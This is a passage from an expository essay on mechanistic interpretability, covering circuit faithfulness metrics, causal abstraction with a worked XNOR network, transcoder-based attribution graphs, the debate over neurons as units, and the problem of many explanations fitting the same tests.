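A score of 1 means the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the full network does. Higher scores are possible because some parts of a network work against the answer it gives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that some heads add 5 to the logit difference and others subtract 2, for a total of 3. If full ablation gives 0, a circuit with only the helpful heads scores 5/3, or about 1.7. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found "negative name movers", heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to, and suggested that these might stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

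Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, got scores both far above and far below 1. They studied sentences with ambiguous beginnings, such as "After the politician signed the bill", which could continue with a comma or "was". They built circuits from sparse autoencoder features and set all other features to zero, except in the earliest layers. On sentences of this type, a circuit of 65 features in Pythia-70m, a very small research model, scored 3.48. On a second type, like "The guitarist knew the song", a circuit of 179 features in Gemma-2-2B scored 0.07. The other two combinations of model and sentence type scored 0.20 and 0.23.

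Hanna and Mueller think the circuit scored 3.48 because it probably lacks many important features that lower the metric. The 3.48 is also an average of ratios over only 24 sentences, so a few extreme sentences may have contributed. Hanna and Mueller attribute the score of 0.07 to having too few features for a much larger model. When they included weaker features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, too many for people to label by hand.

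These bad scores show that the circuits are not full accounts of the behaviour, but their features may still do what the researchers think they do. When Hanna and Mueller turned Pythia's features for grammatical subjects and objects up or down, the model's preferred reading reversed on almost 8,000 sentences of each type. Changing random features had no such effect.

### A circuit for learning from examples

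A more recent case is *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026). In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Gao and Gao give a model up to a dozen sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after compliments and "bar" after complaints, and then a new sentence to label. They measure the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A margin of 1 nat means that the right label is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one.

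In Qwen3-4B, a downloadable model from Alibaba, attention heads in the middle layers record at each label what kind of sentence came before it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads attend to labels whose sentences match the new one and copy them. The readers tend to favour recent examples, and about two dozen "brake" heads correct for this by suppressing whichever label came last. Removing the brakes nearly triples the margin but leaves the model biased towards the last label.

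To test the circuit, Gao and Gao kept 79 heads and replaced the output of all the others at the last position of the prompt. They report that the circuit keeps about 60% of the margin. When they drew the replacements from other prompts, the margin fell from 0.55 to 0.27 nats for labels like "foo" and "bar", and from 1.14 to 0.67 for rarer words. Keeping a random set of about as many heads did no better than keeping none. Dividing the new margin by the original gives 49% for labels like "foo" and "bar" and 59% for rarer words, but the normalised formula gives 59% and 51%, so the choice of formula changes which kind of label the circuit appears to handle better.

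The source of the replacement values mattered far more. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, their initial 67 heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all. They think these values pushed the network into a state unlike any its later layers normally receive. In an early version, they also mixed up prompts with different pairs of labels, which could shift the results by up to a nat.

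Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are meaningful words. With all 189 heads, the circuit's margin exceeded the intact model's by 0.89 nats for labels like "foo" and by 1.26 nats for rarer words, making it more than double the model's margin in both cases. This happens because many of the late heads still outside the circuit reduce the margin. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. It has enough parts to produce the right answer, but it matches the model less closely than the smaller circuit, whose margin differed from the model's by only 0.28 and 0.47 nats.

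Both results concern only the last step, because Gao and Gao replaced heads at the final position and let the rest of the prompt run normally. Their evidence for how the model records the examples comes from other experiments, in which they swapped sentences and labels.

### Two aims, two metrics

Whether 189 heads are better than 79 depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the parts that help a model do a task and finding all the parts that affect how it does the task, including harmful ones. *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has a separate metric for each:

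$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it is allowed to keep a proportion $k$ of the network's connections. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the average score over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is the average distance between the score and 1, and 0 is best. A method whose circuits all scored 2 would have an excellent CPR of 2 but a poor CMD of 1. In practice, the benchmark estimates both from circuits of about ten sizes, starting at 0.1% of the connections.

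The benchmark uses four models and four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. It keeps some test data private so that nobody can tune a method to it. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7. The best method overall, which Hanna and colleagues had introduced, estimates the importance of every connection from gradients, because ablating connections one at a time is slow (GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them). This method's CMD on the indirect object task was 0.04 or lower in all four models. On the harder set of school science questions, the lowest CMD of any method was 0.18.

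*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports on an open competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Nikankin and others discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples, and got especially good CMD scores, as low as 0.01. Mondorf and others averaged the results of several methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric.

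The two aims can lead to very different circuits. On the indirect object task in Gemma-2-2B, Hanna and colleagues' method has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single series of circuits could have both scores, since circuits that average 3.20 are on average at least 2.20 away from 1. The same importance estimates must therefore have produced two sets of circuits, one that exaggerates the model's behaviour and one that closely matches it.

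*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying connections that work against the answer, because including them in a circuit lowers $f$ and raises CMD. The objection is fair if the aim is to list influential parts. But a circuit that is supposed to behave like the model should not get credit for including the opposing connections without the ones they normally counterbalance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still reports CMD for a newer method on Llama 3.1.

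### What a good score leaves open

A good score shows that the circuit's parts are enough to roughly reproduce the network's answers on the inputs tested and with the chosen ablation. This is more than the table of state capitals could show, because a circuit is made of the network's own parts.

The circuit's score does not depend on how its parts are described. If Wang and colleagues had wrongly described the name movers as heads that count commas, the circuit would still have scored 87%. Their evidence that these heads copy names came from a separate test, in which they calculated what each name mover would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

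Removing parts of a network can also change how the rest of it behaves. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads that do not normally move the name took over. An ablated network can therefore produce the right output through a mechanism that the intact network hardly uses. Hanna and colleagues add that many different circuits may reach the same score, and that a high-scoring circuit may lack important heads that lower performance.

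Some evidence suggests that a method can match a network's outputs well without finding the right parts. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the indirect object task with a circuit they knew in advance, then checked how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. Ablating connections one at a time scored 0.28 out of 1, worse than random rankings (0.44). Yet on the same task in GPT-2 small, this method had the best score of any for matching outputs (a CMD of 0.02, where lower is better). This evidence is weak because the two scores come from different models and the team ran this slow method on fewer examples.

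A high score on one set of inputs also doesn't guarantee a high score on others. Hanna and colleagues took circuits that scored at least 0.85 on their own tasks and tested them on each other's tasks. Most pairs scored close to zero. The circuit for naming categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") scored 0.61 on matching capitals to countries, but the circuit for capitals scored only 0.20 on categories.

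### When prediction is all that matters

One could reply that if someone only wants to know what the network will answer, an explanation that gives the right answers on the kind of input they care about is enough, even if its mechanism differs from the network's. Mueller and colleagues do not go this far, but they consider finding the parts that help with a task a valid aim in its own right, alongside explaining the full algorithm.

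For familiar inputs, reproducing the network's outputs is enough, but it doesn't require a circuit. Anyone who has the network can run it to get its exact answers. Someone without it could use the rule "choose the person who isn't giving the drink", which matches GPT-2 small's choice 99.3% of the time and requires no knowledge of attention heads.

The rule is much less reliable on inputs that nobody has tried. Wang and colleagues expected the model to have trouble when both names occur twice, because their circuit relies on detecting repeated names. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit, given enough effort.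 But the rule gives no reason to look for them, since it predicts "Mary" in both cases.

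## Must an explanation match the network's internal steps?

Wang and colleagues could predict where GPT-2 small would go wrong because one step in their circuit detects the repeated name. Such a prediction is worth trusting only if the network takes that step. Researchers can't directly compare a step described in words with activations, so they often change the step in the explanation, change the matching part of the network, and check whether the effects are the same.

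### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple description of a system has the same cause-and-effect structure as a detailed one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to define what it takes for a brain or neural network to carry out an algorithm. They treat both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from others. An alignment map, $\tau$, gives the algorithm's state for each state of the network. A second map, $\omega$, does the same for interventions, so that overwriting certain neurons counts as setting a certain variable in the algorithm.

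There are then two ways to work out what an intervention does. One is to intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms. The other is to translate the intervention first, make it in the algorithm, and run the algorithm. The theory demands that both give the same result:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $i$ is any intervention that $\omega$ covers. Choosing an input counts as an intervention too, so giving the same outputs is a special case.

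A contract written in two languages must pass a similar test. If the parties amend a clause in the French text and translate the result, they should get the same English text as if they had amended the English clause directly. But an amendment changes only the clause it names, whereas a change to one part of a network affects everything computed from that part. The test is much harder for an explanation of a network because it must also get those later effects right.

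### A network that compares pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the same relation holds in both. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs, such as a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces, or if they differ within both pairs. It is "no" if only one pair matches.

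An obvious algorithm has three steps. Its inputs are the four objects, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each coded as 0 or 1. The first step sets $B_1$ to 1 if $A_1$ equals $A_2$ and to 0 otherwise. The second sets $B_2$ in the same way from $A_3$ and $A_4$, and the third sets the answer $C$ in the same way from $B_1$ and $B_2$. An XNOR gate checks whether two binary values are equal, so this algorithm is a circuit of three XNOR gates.

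The network has four inputs, two layers of four neurons and one output. It computes

$$h^{(1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x), \qquad h^{(2)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h^{(1)}), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_3h^{(2)}),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and

$$D = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} D & 0 \\ 0 & D \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_3 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & -0.99 & -0.99 \end{bmatrix}.$$

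Each row holds the weights of one neuron, and each 0 in $W_1$ stands for a block of four zeros. The last two entries of $W_3$ must be negative, or the network's output would be wrong when both pairs are unlike.

The alignment map matches $B_1$ with the first two neurons of the first layer. $B_1$ is 1 if those neurons are equal and 0 if they differ. The next two neurons determine $B_2$ in the same way. The answer $C$ is 1 if the output $y$ is zero and 0 if it is positive.

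In the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The first layer is (0, 0, 0, 1), so $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$. The output is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, which is positive and so means "no", the correct answer.

Now make an interchange intervention. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), whose first pair is unlike, the first two neurons are (1, 0). Copy those two values into the run on (1, 1, 0, 1) and let the rest of the network continue:

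| | Ordinary run | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, $h^{(1)}$ | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Second layer, $h^{(2)}$ | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Output, $y$ | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | no | yes |
| Algorithm's $B_1$, $B_2$ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | no | yes |

The network now gives the wrong answer for its input, and the algorithm predicts this mistake. With $B_1$ set to 0, both pairs count as unlike, so the relation is the same in both pairs.

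The algorithm has no variable for the network's second layer. Causal abstraction allows this because it tests only the steps that an explanation includes. The table of state capitals passes the same test trivially, since it has no intermediate steps to test. So an explanation can leave out some of the network's steps, as long as each step it includes behaves like the corresponding step in the network.

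The match also holds only for a limited range of values. Suppose someone sets the first neuron to 300, which no input of zeros and ones could produce. With the second pair still unlike, the output becomes $299 - 0.99 \times 301 = 1.01$, so the network's answer is "no" where the algorithm predicts "yes". Interchange interventions avoid this because they use only values that the network produces on real inputs.

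### Measuring a partial match

Networks that learn a task from data rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly. The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{L}_{b\leftarrow s} = \mathcal{H}_{b\leftarrow s}\big].$$

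Each pair in $P$ consists of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. $\mathcal{L}_{b\leftarrow s}$ is the network's answer on $b$ after the researcher sets one part of the network to the value it has on $s$, and $\mathcal{H}_{b\leftarrow s}$ is the algorithm's answer after the corresponding change. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if not.

The hand-built network scores 100% on inputs of zeros and ones. To judge a lower score, we need to know what a useless explanation would get. If someone matched $B_1$ with neurons that had no effect on the output, the exchange would never change the network's answer. With all inputs equally likely, the exchange alters $B_1$ only half the time, so this explanation would still score 50%.

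A score below 100% isn't always a reason to change the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that behaves like the XNOR circuit except that it treats one unlike pair as a match. An algorithm that included this exception would fit perfectly, but they suggest the plain algorithm could explain more, since it is simpler and may predict better. It also lets us describe the network's wrong answer as an error caused by misrepresenting that pair.

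In trained networks, the variables are rarely as neatly placed as in the hand-built one. When researchers trained a network on the task with the pairs, they could not match $B_1$ and $B_2$ with any sets of neurons. They found a match only after rotating the activations, which means describing the same points with a new set of axes. Distributed alignment search is a method for finding such a rotation. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until exchanging values along the new axes has the effects the algorithm predicts. Because the rotation is adjusted to score well, a fair test has to use inputs that the search did not use.

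Causal scrubbing is a similar check, but it replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and tests whether the network's behaviour stays the same. In the XNOR network, the first two neurons are (1, 0) if the first pair is 1 and 0, and (0, 1) if it is 0 and 1. Both patterns mean that the inputs in the pair differ, so replacing one pattern with the other should leave the answer unchanged, and it does.

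### "Translation" as a technical term

A rotation is an example of what Geiger and colleagues call a translation, a one-to-one recoding of a system's variables that lets anyone recover the original without loss. Translations between languages almost never meet this standard. For example, a reader can't recover the original "holy kiss" from Phillips's "hearty handshake".

Recodings can make steps count as matching even when two circuits compute the answer differently. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task, with intermediate variables $D_1$ and $D_2$. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, as $B_1$ did. $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Nothing uses $D_1$, so overwriting it doesn't change the answer. Yet a one-to-one recoding turns this circuit into the original one, because comparing $D_1$ with $D_2$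 always gives the right value for $B_2$. Setting $B_1$ in the second circuit means fixing $D_1$ and also rewiring $D_2$ so that it depends only on the second pair.

Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would say that this circuit carries out the three-step algorithm. They suggest that, in a sense, it does represent whether the first pair matches, though in the whole rewiring operation rather than in any particular value. But someone told that the circuit "compares each pair and then compares the results" will expect a change to the first comparison to alter the answer, so by that standard the description is misleading. Geiger and colleagues also adopt the criterion that a system must use the information a representation carries, and $D_1$ by itself does not meet it.

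Most work on language models therefore allows only linear recodings, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a large pretrained language model that stores this kind of variable non-linearly, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do. Researchers need some limit, because unrestricted recodings would let them match practically any network to any algorithm.

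Gauderis and colleagues add that a correspondence between parts can be valid but uninformative. For example, it would always be correct to describe every component of a network as "a mathematical function". They therefore require each description to be detailed enough to reconstruct what its component does, within some tolerance.

### Replacement models

A researcher needs a candidate algorithm to test an explanation with causal abstraction, but nobody has one for most of what a language model does. Researchers can instead train a replacement model, a more readable imitation of the original, and trace how it reaches its output. Anthropic produced the graph for the Dallas sentence this way.

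MLPs are the main obstacle. Sparse autoencoders can split the activations before and after an MLP into features, but they do not show how the first set of features produces the second. A transcoder does, because it learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. It is a much wider layer than the MLP, and only a few of its features are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

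Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduce Anthropic's version of the method, which uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitation of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

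$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}a^{\ell'},$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the real MLP outputs and penalises it for using many features. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token.

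When the team replaced all the MLPs in this model with the transcoder, the resulting model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of the prompts. The prompts were harder than average, because the team kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, the resulting model is not a behaviourally faithful stand-in for the original. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, and the errors accumulate.

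### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model that is valid only for the prompt they are studying. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method to image generators and lists the substitutions. The researchers fix the attention weights and the factors that rescale the activations at the values they had when the original model processed the input. They also replace each MLP with a transcoder and add a fixed error term to correct its output. If the MLP produced 7 and the transcoder gives 5, the error term is 2.

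With these corrections, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt it was built for. This is true by construction, so it is no evidence that the explanation is right. Even a terrible transcoder would produce this match, with larger error terms. Each error term is a list of unlabelled numbers that corrects the transcoder's output without explaining what the transcoder missed.

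The frozen values also make the connections between features simple enough to add up. Ameisen and colleagues draw them as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of a link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s w_{s\to t},$$

the activation of $s$ multiplied by a fixed weight. The links into a feature add up to its total input, before JumpReLU applies its threshold. The team then removes the least influential nodes and links and groups similar features by hand.

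For instance, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, separate paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the right place, and these features lead to "DAG".

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error terms. As an invented example, suppose a graph is a chain of three links and 20% of the input at each link comes from errors. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. One representative graph, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available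 via" and the answer "telephone", had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

The graphs treat the attention weights as fixed, so they do not explain why the model attends to one word and not another. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph shows that Claude answered "B" because of a feature that responds to text following the letter B. It leaves out the most interesting part, which is how Claude knew that 1945 was correct.

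### The same answer by a different route

A transcoder that imitates an MLP perfectly on its training data may still work differently inside. Olah shows this with a toy network that turns each number in a list into its absolute value. It needs two neurons for each position, since

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned these same two features for each position. He then changed the data so that 5% of the lists were identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this list and produced its answer in one step. The network has no such feature and computes the answer as it does for any other list. The transcoder learned the extra feature because training penalises active features, and one memorised feature incurs a smaller penalty than three general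 ones.

The network and the transcoder give the same outputs on the repeated list, but different ones when the input changes slightly. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the network's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1. A memorised feature raises or lowers all three together, so it might produce 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Anyone who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the first number affects the second and third outputs.

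To fix this, Olah trains the transcoder to respond to small changes in the input as the original does. This removed the memorised feature but slightly distorted some of the others. He describes the work as very preliminary. He also expects that matching the responses perfectly would be a mistake in real models, where some responses are side effects of superposition.

Cross-layer transcoders may be biased towards explanations with too few steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show Copenhagen features activating one another along a seven-step path, and Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this to features in the first layer. This shorter explanation is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfaithful to the extent that the original model also uses the longer route.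 *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tested the method on small logical circuits with known steps and found that it could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step connections. This matters for the Dallas sentence because the two-step account is a claim about the number and order of steps.

### Testing the graph on the original

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graphs' predictions. In one test, Claude added 36 and 59. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the path for the last digit weakened, the path for the approximate size of the sum hardly changed, and Claude answered 98. They advise against reading too much into the exact digits. The 8 in 98 matches the last digit of 9 plus 9, but when they suppressed the features for a number ending in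 9, Claude answered 91, where the same reasoning, using 6 plus 6, would suggest 92.

For a broader test, they switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how each feature further along responded. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the resulting activations. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). They agreed much less over the following layers, especially in size.

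These results are less impressive than the team's individual case studies, in which the predicted effects usually appeared. But the tests in the case studies were easier to pass, because the team typically changed whole groups of features at once, checked only whether other features became stronger or weaker, and chose the layers where the change had the most effect. They also explain that when attention is frozen, the experiment is almost bound to confirm a direct link between two features. The real test is whether the effects continue to later features. If A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A should weaken C as well.

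In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested such an intermediate step. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it names the profession. In Qwen-3 14B, the graph shows features for "accountant" activating features that promote "an". Suppressing the accountant features made the model worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly preferred "a", making these features five times as strong greatly improved its choice, but strengthening random features did not.

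The accountant features might have promoted "an" directly, without the intermediate step in the graph. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. The effects were much weaker, which supports the intermediate step. However, the evidence covers only half of the task, because neither intervention made much difference when the correct word was "a".

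Perturbation experiments therefore support many of the short claims researchers draw from these graphs, such as "this feature activates that one, which promotes this word". They give much less support to a whole graph read link by link from input to output.

### Which units should correspond?

Researchers who want an explanation to match a network's internal steps have to choose the units in which to describe those steps. Until recently, most chose learned features over neurons because each neuron seemed to combine too many unrelated concepts to interpret. In the fall of 2026, several studies argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

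*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the boldest claim, that most neurons are readable when their positive and negative activations are treated separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed from a single idea. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If neurons are this readable, researchers can study the network itself instead of training a second model that may work differently.

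Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and grants that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as "one thing". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

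Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" in response to two otherwise unrelated questions, one about the fourth Gospel and one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. This is compatible with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because a neuron can have the same effect whichever input makes it fire.

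Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features over neurons. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better on their measures of readability and accuracy. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace circuits. On practical tasks, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods can, but are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

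An explanation that involves thousands of neurons is hard to read even if each neuron is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of removing weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

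Explaining a network through its own neurons avoids the risk of describing a substitute model that works differently, but neurons may not be the right units for every step. In the network trained to compare pairs, "the first pair matches" corresponded to a direction across several neurons. An explanation in terms of single neurons could describe each one accurately and still miss that step.

Parameter decomposition splits the trained weights into components that add up to the original weights, and looks for a split in which each input needs only a few components. In the hand-built XNOR network, for example, the matrix $W_1$ is the sum of two matrices, one containing only the top-left block, which compares the first pair, and one containing only the bottom-right block, which compares the second. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first component contributes nothing, so removing it would not change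 the answer.

Because the components add up to the real weights, this approach doesn't need error terms to correct an inaccurate imitation. But many different splits add up to the same weights, so researchers still have to show that the components they choose correspond to separate mechanisms. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that the method had had initial success in small-scale settings. Shi and colleagues now count it as one of four main families of methods for finding features, alongside probes, sparse dictionaries and replacement methods such as transcoders.

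Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down completely into readable parts, whichever units turned out to be best. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team has shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. It did so partly because it needs to investigate misbehaviour in current models and is concerned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

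## When several explanations pass the same tests, is one of them right?

W. V. Quine doubted that there is always one right translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any known one. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then tests the guess by pointing at other rabbits and asking "Gavagai?" People agree every time. But they would also agree if the word meant "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also its parts and stages.

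Asking more questions may not settle which translation is right. The linguist could point at a rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. An ear and a foot are different parts, so a "yes" favours "rabbit" over "rabbit part" if we assume that the word translated as "same" means "same". A rival who translates that word as "belongs with" can keep "rabbit part" and expect the same "yes". Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still be incompatible.

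Quine held that the rival translation manuals would fit all possible evidence, and that there is no further fact about which one is right. An ordinary lack of evidence is different. If scholars can't tell whether a word on a damaged tablet means "barley" or "wheat", another tablet might settle it, and even if none turns up, the scribe meant one or the other.

Quine was writing about people, and researchers who study neural networks can gather far more evidence than his linguist could, because they can read and change every activation. If rival explanations still pass the same tests, either a better test would distinguish them or there is nothing left to find out.

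### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained a network so small that they could search its possible explanations exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The team counted 56 such algorithms that could fit in a network of this depth.

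They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm's steps would. They tried only two algorithms, and both fit perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. All these explanations scored perfectly on their tests, so we can't use the scores to choose between them.

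Some of the disagreement comes from treating each neuron as either on or off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron looks like an OR gate if "on" means above 0.3, and like an AND gate if it means above 0.7. Both labels roughly summarize a neuron that counts how many inputs are 1. But the choice of threshold can't explain why 85 different sets of parts each perform the whole computation.

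The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. But the numbers fell when they trained one network to compute up to four logical functions at once. A language model has far more parts than these networks but also uses them for far more tasks, so we can't infer from these counts how many explanations to expect there.

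### Two circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for rival circuits in a real language model, GPT-2, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used the indirect object task, in which the model has to predict that John gave the drink to Mary. Their search learns an on/off switch for each connection in the network and penalises connections that an earlier circuit uses. To test a circuit, they set all connections outside it to zero and checked whether the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the other name.

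They found two circuits that got every sentence right, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289. The circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appear in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. The team collected 20 circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

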